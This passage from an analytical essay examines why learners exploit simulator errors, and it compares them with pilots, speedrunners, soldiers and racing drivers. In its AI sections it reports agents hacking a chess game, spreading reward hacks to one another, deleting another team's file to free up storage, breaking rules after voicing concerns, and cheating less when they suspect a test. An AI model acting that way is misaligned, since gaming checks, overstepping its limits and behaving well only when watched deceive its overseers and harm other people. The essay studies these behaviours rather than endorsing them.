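Muratore and colleagues worked out a version of the optimizer's curse for simulators. Their learner trains on several randomly drawn versions of a simulator, which differ in properties such as mass and friction, and it maximizes its average return over the versions drawn. They define the simulation optimization bias as

bias = average, over all possible draws, of the best score on the versions drawn − the highest average score that any single policy can earn over all versions

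The bias is never negative because the learner could always choose the policy with the highest average score over all versions. The best score on any draw of versions is therefore at least as high as that policy's score on the same draw. Over many draws, that policy's score averages out to its overall average, so the best score must average at least that much.

For example, a robot might have to cross a floor that is equally likely to be grippy or slippery. Long strides earn 100 points on the grippy floor and nothing on the slippery one, a skating gait does the reverse, and a careful shuffle earns 60 on both. If the learner trains on one randomly drawn floor, it picks the specialist gait for that floor and scores 100. No policy averages more than 60 over both floors, so the training score exceeds the best achievable average by 40, which is the bias. The specialist itself averages only 50,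 so its training score overstates its own average by 50.

If the learner draws two floors, they match half the time and the best score is 100. The other half, they differ and the shuffle scores best, with 60. The best score therefore averages 80, and the bias drops to 20, or to 15 with three draws. Muratore and colleagues prove that adding versions can never increase the bias, which is one argument for training on many of them.

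As *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* points out, the theorem covers only a target that comes from the same distribution as the training versions. It therefore describes a learner that has adapted too closely to the particular masses and frictions it drew. If all the versions share the same faulty contact code, the bias can be zero while the learner exploits the fault in every one. Whether a learner exploits a shared fault like this depends mainly on whether the search finds it.

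### How a search finds a rare glitch

Suppose that one controller in a million triggers a glitch worth more than any honest policy can earn. The probability that N randomly chosen controllers include at least one that triggers it is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^N

The chance of finding the glitch at least once is 0.005% in 50 tries, 63% in a million, and 99.995% in ten million. Someone who tried 50 controllers and watched each one closely would almost certainly conclude that the glitch did not exist. A learner that tried ten million in the same simulator would almost certainly find it, and would then keep it because it scored best. Millions of tries are ordinary in reinforcement learning.

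However, learners mostly use hill-climbing, which means they make small changes to the current policy and keep those that raise the score. They rarely pick controllers at random. Whether hill-climbing finds a glitch sooner than random search depends on how the score changes along the way.

Suppose a controller has 20 on-off settings and a glitch requires one exact combination of them. There are 1,048,576 combinations, so random search needs about a million tries on average. If partial use of the glitch also raises the score, with each correct setting adding a few points, a hill-climber can flip the settings one at a time, keep every flip that helps and reach the full glitch after at most 20 flips. If only the complete combination raises the score, the hill-climber can't tell which flips bring it closer and does no better than random search. If partial combinations lower the score, it does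 worse than random search because it keeps moving away from the glitch.

Errors in simulated physics often reward gradual exploitation in this way. With the Open Ant's faulty contact settings, for instance, even a little jitter presumably moved the robot, and more jitter moved it further. The energy that Euler's method adds to a bouncing weight also rises steadily with the speed of the bounce. The memory overflow in Feldt's simulated aircraft brakes offered no such gradual reward, because more force only raised the penalty until the overflow occurred. Evolution still found the overflow quickly, perhaps because many of the random starting programs applied absurdly large forces.

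HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner simulated in MuJoCo, provides a clear example of a glitch on the far side of a dip in reward. It earns reward for moving forward fast. In *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) trained it with a method that builds its own neural-network model of the simulator and uses that model to plan actions. Experts usually adjust the many settings of such methods by hand, but Zhang and colleagues had a program do it. This added a search for high-scoring settings to the method's own search for high-scoring actions.

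In *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* (Lambert, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), returns rose to about ten times what the hand-tuned settings had achieved. Some of the learners had stopped running and begun to cartwheel, building up so much speed that the MuJoCo simulator failed with a numerical overflow. The paper gives an example of the logged warnings, which reports a huge value and an unstable simulation.

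One of their tuning programs trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst with copies of the best that had slightly different settings. In its best experiment, the top five learners averaged around 50,000 points. A more cautious variant also returned a learner to an earlier checkpoint whenever its performance dropped sharply. It reliably produced fast runners, but when it tuned the planning settings, it never produced the cartwheel, and most of its learners finished at around 10,000 points. Zhang and colleagues explain that a cheetah has to fall over before it can learn to roll, and the variant undid every fall. Reversing these temporary losses made the search less likely to reach the glitch.

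No physical HalfCheetah exists, so nobody can measure the gap between simulated and real performance. A real machine of that shape might manage a cartwheel, but it could not accelerate without limit, as Zhang and colleagues say the bug allowed.

### Does stronger optimization exploit more?

The HalfCheetah result suggests that better optimizers exploit more errors, but it concerns one bug in one task. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested the idea more systematically in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting epidemic restrictions, dosing insulin and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained neural networks on these rewards, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, and then scored the trained networks with the reward they cared about.

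The flaws were in the rewards rather than the simulators, so this is evidence by analogy, but the analogy is close because here too the learner maximizes a true score plus an error. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those five it fell suddenly at a certain size. One traffic task rewarded average speed as a stand-in for short commutes. Small networks merged their car onto the highway, but larger ones stopped it on the ramp, which let the many cars already on the highway go faster and left the people on the ramp stuck.

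Pan and colleagues also strengthened the optimizer in ways other than increasing its size. When they let the traffic controller choose its accelerations more finely, the flawed reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. When they trained longer on one version of Riverraid, both rewards rose at first, and then the true one declined. The two rewards still correlated positively in most of the tasks they checked, though not in the merging task, so someone who compared them on ordinary runs would usually have found decent agreement.

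In the other four cases, however, larger networks did not lower the true reward. One of these was a Riverraid task that rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks generally flew better in it and also earned more true reward. This task produced the only simulator error in the study. Some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game went on, so they survived without shooting. Pan and colleagues do not report how many agents did this, so it is unclear whether larger networks were more likely to find the bug.

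These experiments are old by the field's standards, and newer tests mostly involve agents built on large language models, which read a task in words and carry it out on a computer. Palisade Research asked such models to beat Stockfish, a chess program far too strong for them. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview tried to hack the game in 36% of its runs, while the later o3 hacked it in 88%. These results appear to fit the same trend, but two models are little evidence, and the newest models don't follow it.

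*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' submissions. When the agents knew only that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and the shared record was still empty, 33% of them cheated. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When many agents search and share their results, only one of them has to discover a loophole, much as the tuning program needed only one cartwheeling cheetah to start making copies of it.

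None of this measures how often a stronger optimizer finds errors in a physics simulator. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants detectable loopholes in computing tasks, so that a program can count automatically how many agents use them. An experiment could apply the same design to a robot simulator by planting a known fault and varying the amount of training. This would test the premise much more directly than anything described here.

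### Might the errors cancel out?

A simulator will overrate some policies and underrate others, and these errors may well roughly cancel out across all policies. The winning policy can still have a large error, because the learner keeps one policy rather than the average of them all. In the worked example with a million policies, the errors averaged zero, but the winner's expected error was 4.9.

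The objection is more convincing for the steps within a single run. Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps, and at each step the simulator gives 0.1 points too much or too little at random. These errors mostly cancel, typically leaving a total error of about 3 points (0.1 × √1,000), so the score for varied, ordinary behavior stays fairly accurate. But in a physics simulator, the same state and action usually produce the same error each time. A policy that keeps returning to a state where the error is in its favor collects an extra 0.1 points on every step, or 100 in total. This may be why exploits are so often repetitive, as with the twitching creatures, jittering robots and cartwheeling cheetah.

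A simulator might also underestimate reward on average. If the errors in the worked example averaged −5 instead of zero, the policy with the highest simulated score out of a million would have an expected error of about −0.1, so the real robot would do slightly better than its simulated score. The search would still favor policies with the most favorable errors, but this effect would no longer outweigh the average underestimate. This holds only if no glitch inflates the simulated reward by far more than the usual spread of errors.

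### Might a learner understand the task and decline?

The arithmetic assumes that a learner accepts any increase in score, as most networks that control simulated robots do. A walking policy receives joint positions and a target speed, but no indication that the walk has to work outside the simulator. A language model can read what a task is for, so it might recognize a glitch and choose not to exploit it.

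The best current models often decline to cheat. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, with results for 20 models averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The test counts as cheating any tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, one agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was using.

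These results are a problem for the claim that a powerful optimizer will "inevitably" exploit whatever it can. GPT-6.2 Astra is far more capable than o3, yet it very rarely cheats on these tasks. The chess experiment was a different test, so its rates are not directly comparable. Evidently, a model can be good at finding loopholes and still rarely use them.

These findings are less informative about training in simulators, because they describe finished models at work. Training makes higher-scoring behavior more common. If a model cheats in 0.8% of runs, and those runs score higher than the honest ones, training on the score will make cheating more frequent. If each round of training doubled the odds of cheating, seven rounds would raise the rate from 0.8% to about 50%. A learner's understanding can slow this process by making cheating rare at the start, but the process stops only if the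 rate is zero or something other than the score counts against cheating.

Other tests suggest that a model can understand a rule and still break it. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for actions that broke the rules of its security tests. It treats its results as lower bounds because its automated monitor can miss cases. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, one model raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found that explicit instructions not to cheat greatly reduced cheating across 22 models but did not end it, and increased it in a few.

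Low rates may also depend on a model knowing that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task with a tempting shortcut, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The share of runs in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's share fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, good behavior that appears only when a learner suspects a test would be a poor safeguard in a long training run.

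The biggest difference between these tests and a simulator is that most cheating in the tests is easy to recognize. Deleting another team's file, for example, is plainly not what anyone wanted. Simulator errors are seldom so obvious, and to avoid exploiting one, a learner would need a more accurate understanding of the real system than the simulator provides. A model with some knowledge of physics might well recognize that something is wrong when a simulated cheetah cartwheels faster and faster without limit. It would have much more trouble with a gait that gets only a little of its speed from faulty friction, and it could keep using that gait without recognizing the error.

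## How pilots and other people treat simulator errors

Pilots also meet simulator errors that they don't recognize, such as pedals that are too soft or a cabin that tilts the wrong way. The argument's third premise is that nothing pushes a pilot toward such errors as strongly as a score pushes a learner. Most of the evidence comes from training experiments, but one accident shows how much a simulator can still mislead a pilot.

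### Why a trainee usually passes over an error

Pilots use simulators to learn to fly the real aircraft well and to stay qualified. A trick that works only in the simulator does not help them fly the aircraft, and it seldom helps them stay qualified because the instructor sees how they flew. A pilot who recovered from a steep bank by fluttering the controls ten times a second would have to explain it afterwards, even if the instruments showed a good recovery.

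The pilot also gets few tries. In late 2001, American Airlines gave its Airbus A300 pilots two four-hour simulator sessions every nine months, according to testimony in *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board. Over a 30-year career, that makes 320 hours, or 9,600 tries if a pilot spent all of them on two-minute exercises. In that many random tries, the chance of finding the one-in-a-million glitch from the earlier example is about 1%. A pilot's real chance would be lower, because fixed procedures make one try much like the next.

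Pilots also know how aircraft behave, so most strange ways of moving the controls never occur to them. This knowledge may matter as much as the number of tries, and a video game experiment gives some idea of its effect.

### A game without familiar cues

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a small browser game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids enemies and spikes, picks up a key and opens a door. They made several versions that kept the same layout and shortest route but changed the pictures, controls or direction of gravity. They recruited 120 people online for each version and asked them to finish as fast as possible, without explaining the aim of the game.

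| Version of the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes |
| Arrow keys reversed | about 3 minutes |
| Whole game turned on its side | about 3 minutes |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 minutes |
| Background that resembles the platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 minutes |
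| Every platform and ladder drawn differently | 7.6 minutes |
| Objects hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 minutes |
| All the visual cues removed | 20 minutes |

In the last version, players died 40 times on average, compared with 3.3 times in the original. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25.

The full game was too hard for the reinforcement learners of the time, so Dubey and colleagues tested one on a smaller game. Turning the objects into plain blocks, hiding them with decoys or making the background resemble the platforms barely changed how long the learner took. Making similar things look different nearly doubled the number of moves it needed, probably because its type of neural network has a built-in bias toward visual similarity. But the learner was very slow in every version. In a simple game that people finished in about 3,000 key presses, it needed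 about 4 million.

People were faster because they guessed what the game was about and tried only what fitted the guess. The same habit can make them miss whatever doesn't fit. In another small game, a robot could walk to a princess, and the researchers hid rewards in the empty space around them. Thirty people assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

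A hidden reward in empty space is quite a good model of a simulator error that raises the score, and the players' expectations kept them away from it. The result is weaker evidence of what people do when they want points, because nobody had told the players there was anything else to collect. With a visible score and a thousand attempts, they would surely have started to explore.

People adapted within a few minutes to the versions with reversed keys or sideways gravity, which changed how the game responded, as a simulator error does. This result is less reassuring, because a pilot could presumably adapt to a faulty rudder pedal just as quickly, without ever deciding to exploit it.

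### Training without motion

False or missing motion is the simulator error that researchers have studied most in pilots. Most airline simulators stand on six mechanical legs that tilt and shake the cabin. The legs cannot reproduce the sustained accelerations of flight, and they give some false cues as they return to the middle of their range. Switching them off produces a large error, because the view outside the window banks while the cabin stays still.

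*Flight Simulator Motion Literature Pertinent to Airline-Pilot Recurrent Training and Evaluation* (Bürki-Cohen, Sparko and Bellman) reviews four experiments from the Volpe Center, a US government transport laboratory. In the first three, two groups of pilots trained in the same simulator, one with the motion on and the other with it off. Both groups then flew with the motion on, so the moving simulator stood in for the aircraft. The researchers chose sudden disturbances, such as an engine failure during takeoff, because motion should help most when something unexpected happens.

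The first experiment, with 42 crews, found very few differences that would matter in service. For the second, NASA engineers helped improve the motion of a Boeing 747 simulator, and 40 pilots flew it. Pilots who trained with motion reacted to the engine failure 0.3 seconds sooner during training. This advantage disappeared once everyone had motion, so the pilots who had trained without it evidently did not need to practice with the cue to use it. On landing, those pilots held their heading and stayed on the runway's radio beam more accurately than the pilots who had trained with motion. A third experiment, with 49 pilots new to the Boeing 717, also found mostly small differences, but this time some favored motion, including better control of airspeed. The fourth replaced the moving legs with a moving seat and found little practical difference.

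Few of the pilots in these experiments noticed when the motion was off. In another study that Bürki-Cohen and colleagues cite, airline pilots reported feeling motion more than 70% of the time when there was none, because a convincing moving picture creates the sensation by itself. In an older experiment, reported in *Simulator Cockpit Motion and the Transfer of Initial Flight Training*, Jacobs (1976) trained beginners in a simulator that randomly reversed the direction of banking motion. According to *Simulator Training*, an article on the aviation news site AVweb, none of them noticed anything unusual, even when the experimenters asked.

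Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, give a similar but less tidy picture. One from 1990 by the Naval Training Systems Center covered five experiments and found no significant difference between training with and without motion. The most thorough, by De Winter, Dodou and Mulder, covered 24 studies. It measures the benefit of motion by d, the difference between the two groups' average performance divided by the standard deviation. When d is 0.84, the average pilot trained with motion does better than about 80% of those trained without it. Bürki-Cohen and colleagues give these results:

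| Group of experiments | Benefit of training with motion (d) |
|---|---|
| Experienced pilots | −0.01 |
| Ordinary maneuvers in airplanes | 0.07 |
| Tests in a real aircraft | 0.10 |
| Responses to disturbances in airplanes | 0.84 |
| Helicopter tasks | 0.86 |
| Tests in a simulator with the same motion as in training | 1.19 |

Motion therefore seems to help beginners, helicopter pilots and people learning to cope with disturbances, at least when the test is also in a simulator. Bürki-Cohen and colleagues object that the analysis mixes old and new equipment, which is a fair criticism of any average over studies from the 1960s onward. De Winter and colleagues themselves found "no evidence that simulator motion improves flight performance in real aircraft", in a passage AVweb quotes.

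Zaal, Schroeder and Chung point out in *Transfer of Training on the Vertical Motion Simulator* that none of the tests in real aircraft used an airliner. They tried to get closer to one by using the world's largest flight simulator, which can move about ten times as far as a normal one. Sixty-one private and other non-airline pilots trained on four difficult airliner tasks with no motion, one of two ordinary amounts of motion, or the full range. All of them then flew with the full range. The motion they had trained with affected where they touched down, how often they set off a second stall warning, how hard they pulled out of a steep bank and how soon they reacted to an engine failure. Some of these effects were only marginally significant, and some went in a direction nobody had predicted. Zaal and colleagues conclude that trainers should not oversimplify the matter, which seems right.

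### Ignored, or merely harmless?

The motion experiments show that pilots can learn despite a simulator error, in this case missing motion. They provide very little evidence about whether pilots would exploit an error, because the lack of motion gave them no way to earn a better grade.

Switching off the motion also leaves the aerodynamic model unchanged, so the same control movements produce the same flight path and only the pilot's sensations differ. A reinforcement learner that received its information from the simulated instruments would not be affected. Even a perfect experiment of this kind therefore could not distinguish people from learners.

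There are also signs that people learn the peculiarities of a simulator. In De Winter's analysis, the benefit of motion is 1.19 when the final test uses the same simulator motion and 0.10 when it uses a real aircraft. Such a difference is what one would expect if part of what trainees learned applied only to the simulator, though the two sets of experiments differed in other ways that could explain some of it. De Winter and colleagues also cite experiments from 1979 and 2008 in which training with weakened or badly delayed motion harmed later performance with different motion. They warn that extra cues can improve performance during training but harm it afterward, because the learner has come to rely on them.

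The US pilots' union, ALPA, made a related argument for moving simulators. It said that the Volpe results showed only how adaptable pilots are, and that a pilot who adapts to a motionless simulator may perform differently in real flight. Bürki-Cohen and colleagues reject this because the pilots who had to adapt did at least as well on the whole. Their argument about motion is stronger than ALPA's. But adaptability is a doubtful safeguard in general, because a pilot can adapt to a harmful error as easily as to a harmless one. Bürki-Cohen and colleagues also mention a "simulator mind set", in which pilots relax too much or do things they would never do in the airplane.

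To test whether pilots ignore simulator errors they could exploit, an experimenter would have to train them in a simulator built so that a bad technique works well, then observe how they fly an aircraft. No airline would agree to that, but American Airlines unintentionally set up part of this experiment in the 1990s.

### American Airlines Flight 587

On the morning of November 12, 2001, American Airlines Flight 587, an Airbus A300, took off from New York for Santo Domingo with the first officer at the controls. A Japan Air Lines Boeing 747 had left the same runway about 1 minute and 40 seconds earlier. Flight 587 twice flew through the 747's wake turbulence, the spinning air that large aircraft leave behind them. The first encounter was mild, but the first officer turned the control wheel rapidly back and forth, as far as 37 degrees.

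At the second encounter, about 15 seconds later, he turned the wheel most of the way to the right and pushed the right rudder pedal. In less than seven seconds, he pushed right, left, right, left and right again. The captain told him to hang on. Then the tail fin broke off, and the airplane crashed into a neighborhood in Queens. All 260 people on board and five people on the ground died.

The rudder, a movable panel on the tail fin, swings the nose sideways. The airplane then flies slightly sideways through the air, which makes it roll. The roll comes after a delay and can be surprisingly strong. If the pilot reverses the pedals during the swing, the forces from the rudder and the sideways flight can combine to overload the fin. The wake alone had not been dangerous. The NTSB found that the fin met its design standard and that the pedal movements had put about twice the maximum load expected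 in service under the certification rules on it.

Part of the reason an airline pilot would do this is a training program that American had developed in 1996, after a review of accidents worldwide found that loss of control was the leading cause. One simulator exercise taught pilots to recover from an extreme bank. The instructor told the pilot that the airplane was taking off behind a heavy jet, often a 747, and gave the usual warning about its wake. After some light turbulence, the instructor pressed a button, and the simulated airplane rolled about 10 degrees one way and then past 90 degrees the other way.

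A competent pilot would normally have stopped the roll long before 90 degrees, so the programmers disabled the wheel and rudder pedals until the bank reached 50 degrees or ten seconds had passed. Their effect then returned over 1.3 seconds, while the airplane's momentum kept it rolling. Nobody told the pilots about this, but instructors told them to react quickly, and some advised using a little rudder.

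The NTSB found that the exercise could teach pilots several false lessons. Real wakes do not throw an A300 onto its side. In pilots' reports from 1988 to 1999, large airliners that met a wake usually banked 30 degrees or less and never more than 60. Because the controls did nothing at first, a pilot could conclude that a wake overpowers them. A pilot might also learn to hold the wheel and pedals at their limits while waiting for them to work, which was sensible and harmless in the simulator. In *Operational Factors*, a presentation to the board, NTSB investigator Ivey adds that the exercise gave no feedback on the forces that such movements would produce.

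The simulator's pedals were also wrong. As an A300 flies faster, a mechanism reduces how far the pedals can travel, so a small push at high speed gives full rudder. At 240 knots the pedals should have stopped at 7.9 degrees. In the simulator, pilots who pushed as far as they could reached 10.3 to 18.9 degrees, and some felt no stop. Investigators traced the difference to software that made the simulated control cables too stretchy.

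In December 2002, six pilots from the investigation each tried the exercise six times. On the first try, all six turned the wheel fully and pushed a rudder pedal. The investigators then had them use four set techniques, from partial wheel with no rudder to full wheel with full rudder. The average maximum bank was between 104 and 107 degrees for every technique. Yet all six pilots doubted that partial wheel without rudder gave enough control.

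In this test, a learner rewarded for keeping the maximum bank small would have gained almost nothing from the rudder, so it would have had no reason to prefer it. A learner rewarded for a fast recovery might well have learned to hold every control at its limit, as the NTSB feared pilots would. The six pilots used the rudder after a briefing that recommended it, in a simulator where using it brought no penalty. Their habit came mainly from what people told them and what the exercise led them to believe, not from trying many techniques and keeping the one that scored highest.

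The first officer had done the program's simulator training only four times, between 1997 and 2000. A captain who had flown with him earlier on a Boeing 727 remembered questioning his heavy use of the rudder in wake turbulence. The first officer insisted that the program had taught him to do it. The captain advised him to be gentler, but on a later flight he was still very quick with the rudder pedals.

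The simulator's share of the blame is less certain. The NTSB wrote that the exercise "could have" given the first officer a false idea of wakes and of the right response. He may have been inclined to overreact anyway. A flight engineer recalled that in 1997 the first officer had abandoned a landing unnecessarily after a minor wake. The A300's pedals were also lighter and more sensitive than those of the other airliners investigators examined, and many pilots wrongly believed that no control movement could break an airplane below a certain speed. The board gave the first officer's rudder movements as the cause, and the rudder design and the training program as contributing factors. Its staff had listed the training before the design, but the board reversed the order, with two members voting against the change.

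American also had a defense, because its classroom instructor had told pilots to use only a little rudder, smoothly, and had warned against kicking the pedal. After the manufacturers and the FAA objected in 1997 to the emphasis on rudder, the airline added another warning to its training video. But one of its managers wrote that same year that the simulators did not behave like the airplane in such maneuvers and would probably give pilots false confidence.

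The airline's head of simulation engineering testified that the maneuvers stayed within valid simulator data and that nobody had altered the manufacturers' aerodynamic tables. If so, most of the harm came from a scenario built on top of a sound model, and someone could check the model against flight data without noticing the problem.

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2004), a letter to the FAA after the accident, reports similar weaknesses in other airlines' programs. The board concluded that simulators without motion, or even simple computer displays, might be better for teaching pilots about upsets, with "less danger of introducing incorrect information". Some trainers already opposed using advanced simulators for upset training because the simulators had known limits in violent upsets. The FAA instead kept full simulators in this training and tightened the standards for them in a 2016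 rule that followed this and other accidents.

The board's suggestion makes sense for people. Pilots know that a picture on a laptop doesn't feel like an A300, so they are less likely to learn a false sense of the pedals from it. A crude simulator doesn't protect a reinforcement learner in this way, because the learner has no other information about airplanes to compare it with. It will adjust its policy to a crude model as readily as to a good one.

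### When people play for the score

Flight 587 shows that pilots can learn from a simulator error without looking for one. Other people search for these errors deliberately and find many.

Speedrunners compete to finish video games as fast as possible. In *Super Mario 64* (1996), the program limits how fast Mario can move forward but not how fast he can move backward. Players discovered that jumping backward up a staircase builds enough speed to pass one that is supposed to be endless until he has collected 70 stars. These players know how real stairs work, but they want the fastest time, are willing to make thousands of attempts, and publish their tricks so that others can start from them. The backward jump and the HalfCheetah's cartwheeling are both possible because the program doesn't limit a quantity that the real world would.

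Unlike a learner, speedrunners can decide that a trick doesn't count. Many games have separate rankings for runs with and without glitches. But the ban on glitches is a rule that people add to the score, and in the rankings that allow glitches, runners use any that save time.

Soldiers have done similar things in combat training. In the US Army's laser system for mock combat, each rifle carries a laser and each soldier wears sensors that register a hit when the beam reaches them. Leaves and thin branches stop a laser beam but not a bullet, so a soldier who wants to survive the exercise can shelter behind a bush that would give no protection in battle. Soldiers also tell of comrades who covered their sensors with tape or a hand. Covering a sensor is simply cheating, whereas sheltering behind the bush exploits a true simulator error. These stories are anecdotes, so we can't tell from them how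 common the behavior is. They are still hard to reconcile with the premise that human trainees ignore simulator errors, because soldiers have every reason to care about real combat, and the wish to win an exercise can apparently override that concern for a while.

Racing games allow a closer comparison between people and learners, because both have driven the same simulated cars. Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to drive in a game known for its realistic physics. Lap times come too rarely to be a useful reward, so the researchers rewarded progress along the track's centerline at every step. With this reward alone, the learner scraped along the wall in sharp curves instead of braking.

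Two faults probably contributed. One was in the reward, where the discount factor weakened the incentive to slow down now in order to be faster after the curve. The other was in the simulator, and the policy depended on it. The simulated car could scrape along a wall at speed, curve after curve, and keep going, while a real car would soon have been too damaged to earn any more reward.

Fuchs and colleagues first tried a fixed penalty for touching the wall. A small penalty didn't stop the learner from touching it, and a large one made the learner brake to a halt and stay there. A penalty proportional to the square of the car's speed, like the energy of a crash, worked. The learner then drove 80 cars at once on four game consoles. After 56 to 73 hours, and about 946,000 kilometers on average, it was faster than all 52,303 people who had recorded times with the same car and track, beating the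 best of them by 0.15 seconds. Now that touching the wall no longer helped, the learner's route around the track resembled that of the best human players.

A human driver has also used the wall on a real track. On October 30, 2022, Ross Chastain was tenth on the last lap of a NASCAR race at Martinsville, Virginia, and needed two more places to reach the championship final. He pressed the accelerator to the floor instead of braking for the last two turns, and let the outside wall guide his car around. He passed five cars and ran the fastest lap that anyone in NASCAR's top series had driven there. Chastain said afterwards that he got the idea from *NASCAR 2005*, a video game he played as a boy, and that he had not known whether it would work.

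The move worked, so it was not an exploited simulator error, at least in terms of finishing position. The game correctly showed that a car can get around a short, tight track faster by riding the wall than by relying on its brakes and tires. It left out the danger to the driver and spectators, and the cost of a wrecked car. Before the next season, NASCAR announced that it would penalize the move on safety grounds, giving real drivers roughly the same reason to avoid it that the wall penalty had given the learner.

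The learner and Chastain used nearly the same trick. The learner used the wall on any sharp curve where it helped. Chastain had known about the trick since childhood but drove in hundreds of races without trying it, because on an ordinary lap he needed the car for the next one and could have been hurt. He used it when a single lap decided his season and the state of the car afterwards hardly mattered, so his incentives were almost the same as those of a player who can reset the game.

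### What remains of the premise

Pilots in ordinary airline training have no comparable drive to exploit simulator errors, because they are training to fly real aircraft, they get few tries in the simulator, and their knowledge of real aircraft keeps most of those tries conventional. Being human does not by itself prevent this behavior, since speedrunners exploit errors in video games. If an airline graded pilots by an automatic score and let them practice at home without limit, they would have many more tries and a goal partly inside the simulator, and the airline should expect some of them to find tricks.

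Knowledge seems to be the weakest of the three protections. Dubey's players missed the hidden rewards because of what they already knew, but they had no reason to search. Knowledge has not stopped speedrunners from finding glitches, and it may even help them, since a person who knows how stairs should work can tell when a staircase is broken. Learners built from language models also know a lot about the world, but if training rewards them only for a simulated score and gives them millions of tries, their situation is more like a speedrunner's than a pilot's.

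The premise also has to allow that simulator errors can mislead pilots. The first officer of Flight 587 met the error without a million tries or a score to maximize, because instructors took him straight to it in an exercise that their airline had designed. He probably trusted what he learned there.

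## What flight simulator standards test

The argument's fourth premise is that simulator standards measure how closely a simulator matches the aircraft in the maneuvers pilots fly. Anyone can check this, because the US government publishes its simulator tests and their tolerances.

Before 1980, US airlines could use simulators to supplement training in the aircraft but not to replace it completely. Since then, pilots have been able to complete some or all of their required training and testing in the better simulators, according to the FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Initial and Continuing Qualification and Use* (2006). That notice introduced the present rules, known as Part 60, and their current text is in the eCFR under the same title.

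### How a simulator qualifies

Part 60 divides full flight simulators, which have a complete cockpit on a moving platform, into four levels. At Level A, the most basic, the platform typically only pitches, rolls and moves up and down, and pilots can't use the simulator to train for taxiing or normal landings. They can use Level B for those tasks, but only in recurrent training. Levels C and D move in all six degrees of freedom, and only they can qualify for training in full stalls and upset recovery. At Level D, engineers must also match the noise and vibration in the cockpit to recordings from the aircraft.

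The airline or training center responsible for a simulator must show that it meets general requirements, passes objective tests that compare it with recorded data, and passes subjective tests in which pilots fly it and judge it. The general requirements include a limit on delay. In new high-level simulators, the instruments and the platform must respond within a tenth of a second of a control movement, not counting any delay in the aircraft itself.

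The data for most objective tests come from an instrumented aircraft. A test pilot flies a maneuver while the instruments record the control movements and the aircraft's response, and engineers note the weather, weight and balance. The simulator then starts from the same conditions and receives the same control movements. Its response must match the aircraft's within a stated tolerance. Level C and D simulators need a program that runs these tests automatically, and the operator must repeat them every year.

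For the subjective tests, a pilot qualified in the aircraft performs a long list of tasks, from starting the engines to parking. The operator then signs a statement that the simulator's performance and handling represent the aircraft's "within the normal operating envelope". If the simulator passes the FAA's own evaluation, the agency issues a certificate that lists the tasks for which pilots may use it.

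### What the recorded maneuvers sample

The table of objective tests in the FAA's *14 CFR Part 60* (2016) has nearly 80 entries on performance and handling. These are four of them:

| Test | Maneuver | Main tolerances |
|---|---|---|
| Normal takeoff | From releasing the brakes to a height of at least 200 feet | ±3 knots of airspeed, ±1.5° of pitch, ±20 feet of height |
| Small pitch input | A minor correction during an approach to landing | ±0.15° per second, or ±20% of the peak pitch rate |
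| Roll response | A turn of the wheel by about a third of its full travel | ±2° per second, or ±10% of the roll rate |
| Rudder response | A sudden push on a pedal, by about a quarter of its full travel | ±2° per second, or ±10% of the rate at which the nose swings |

Where the table gives two limits, the simulator has to meet only the looser one. If a small correction makes the real aircraft pitch at 2 degrees per second, the simulated one may pitch at 1.6 to 2.4. If the real rate is 0.5, the simulated rate may be 0.35 to 0.65, an error of up to 30%. Such errors probably do little harm to a pilot's training, because a pilot on approach keeps watching the result and correcting it.

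The tests mostly cover maneuvers that a pilot would fly in normal service or might need in an emergency, such as an engine failure on takeoff. The control movements are also mostly moderate. One test holds the airplane in a steady sideslip with the rudder near its maximum, but none requires rapid full reversals of the pedals in flight, the movement that broke the tail fin of Flight 587.

Each test also covers a single short run and uses control movements from the test pilot's recording. A learner chooses each movement after seeing how the simulator responded to the last one, so it can reach states that are not in the recording. The pilots in the subjective tests also react to the simulator, but they try to fly it as they would fly the aircraft.

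Manufacturers could in theory tune a simulator to pass its tests and leave it inaccurate everywhere else. The rule forbids this by requiring that the mathematical model not be correct "only at the validation test points". But the objective tests alone could not detect a violation, because they measure the simulator only at those points. Someone would have to notice it while flying the simulator or inspect the model.

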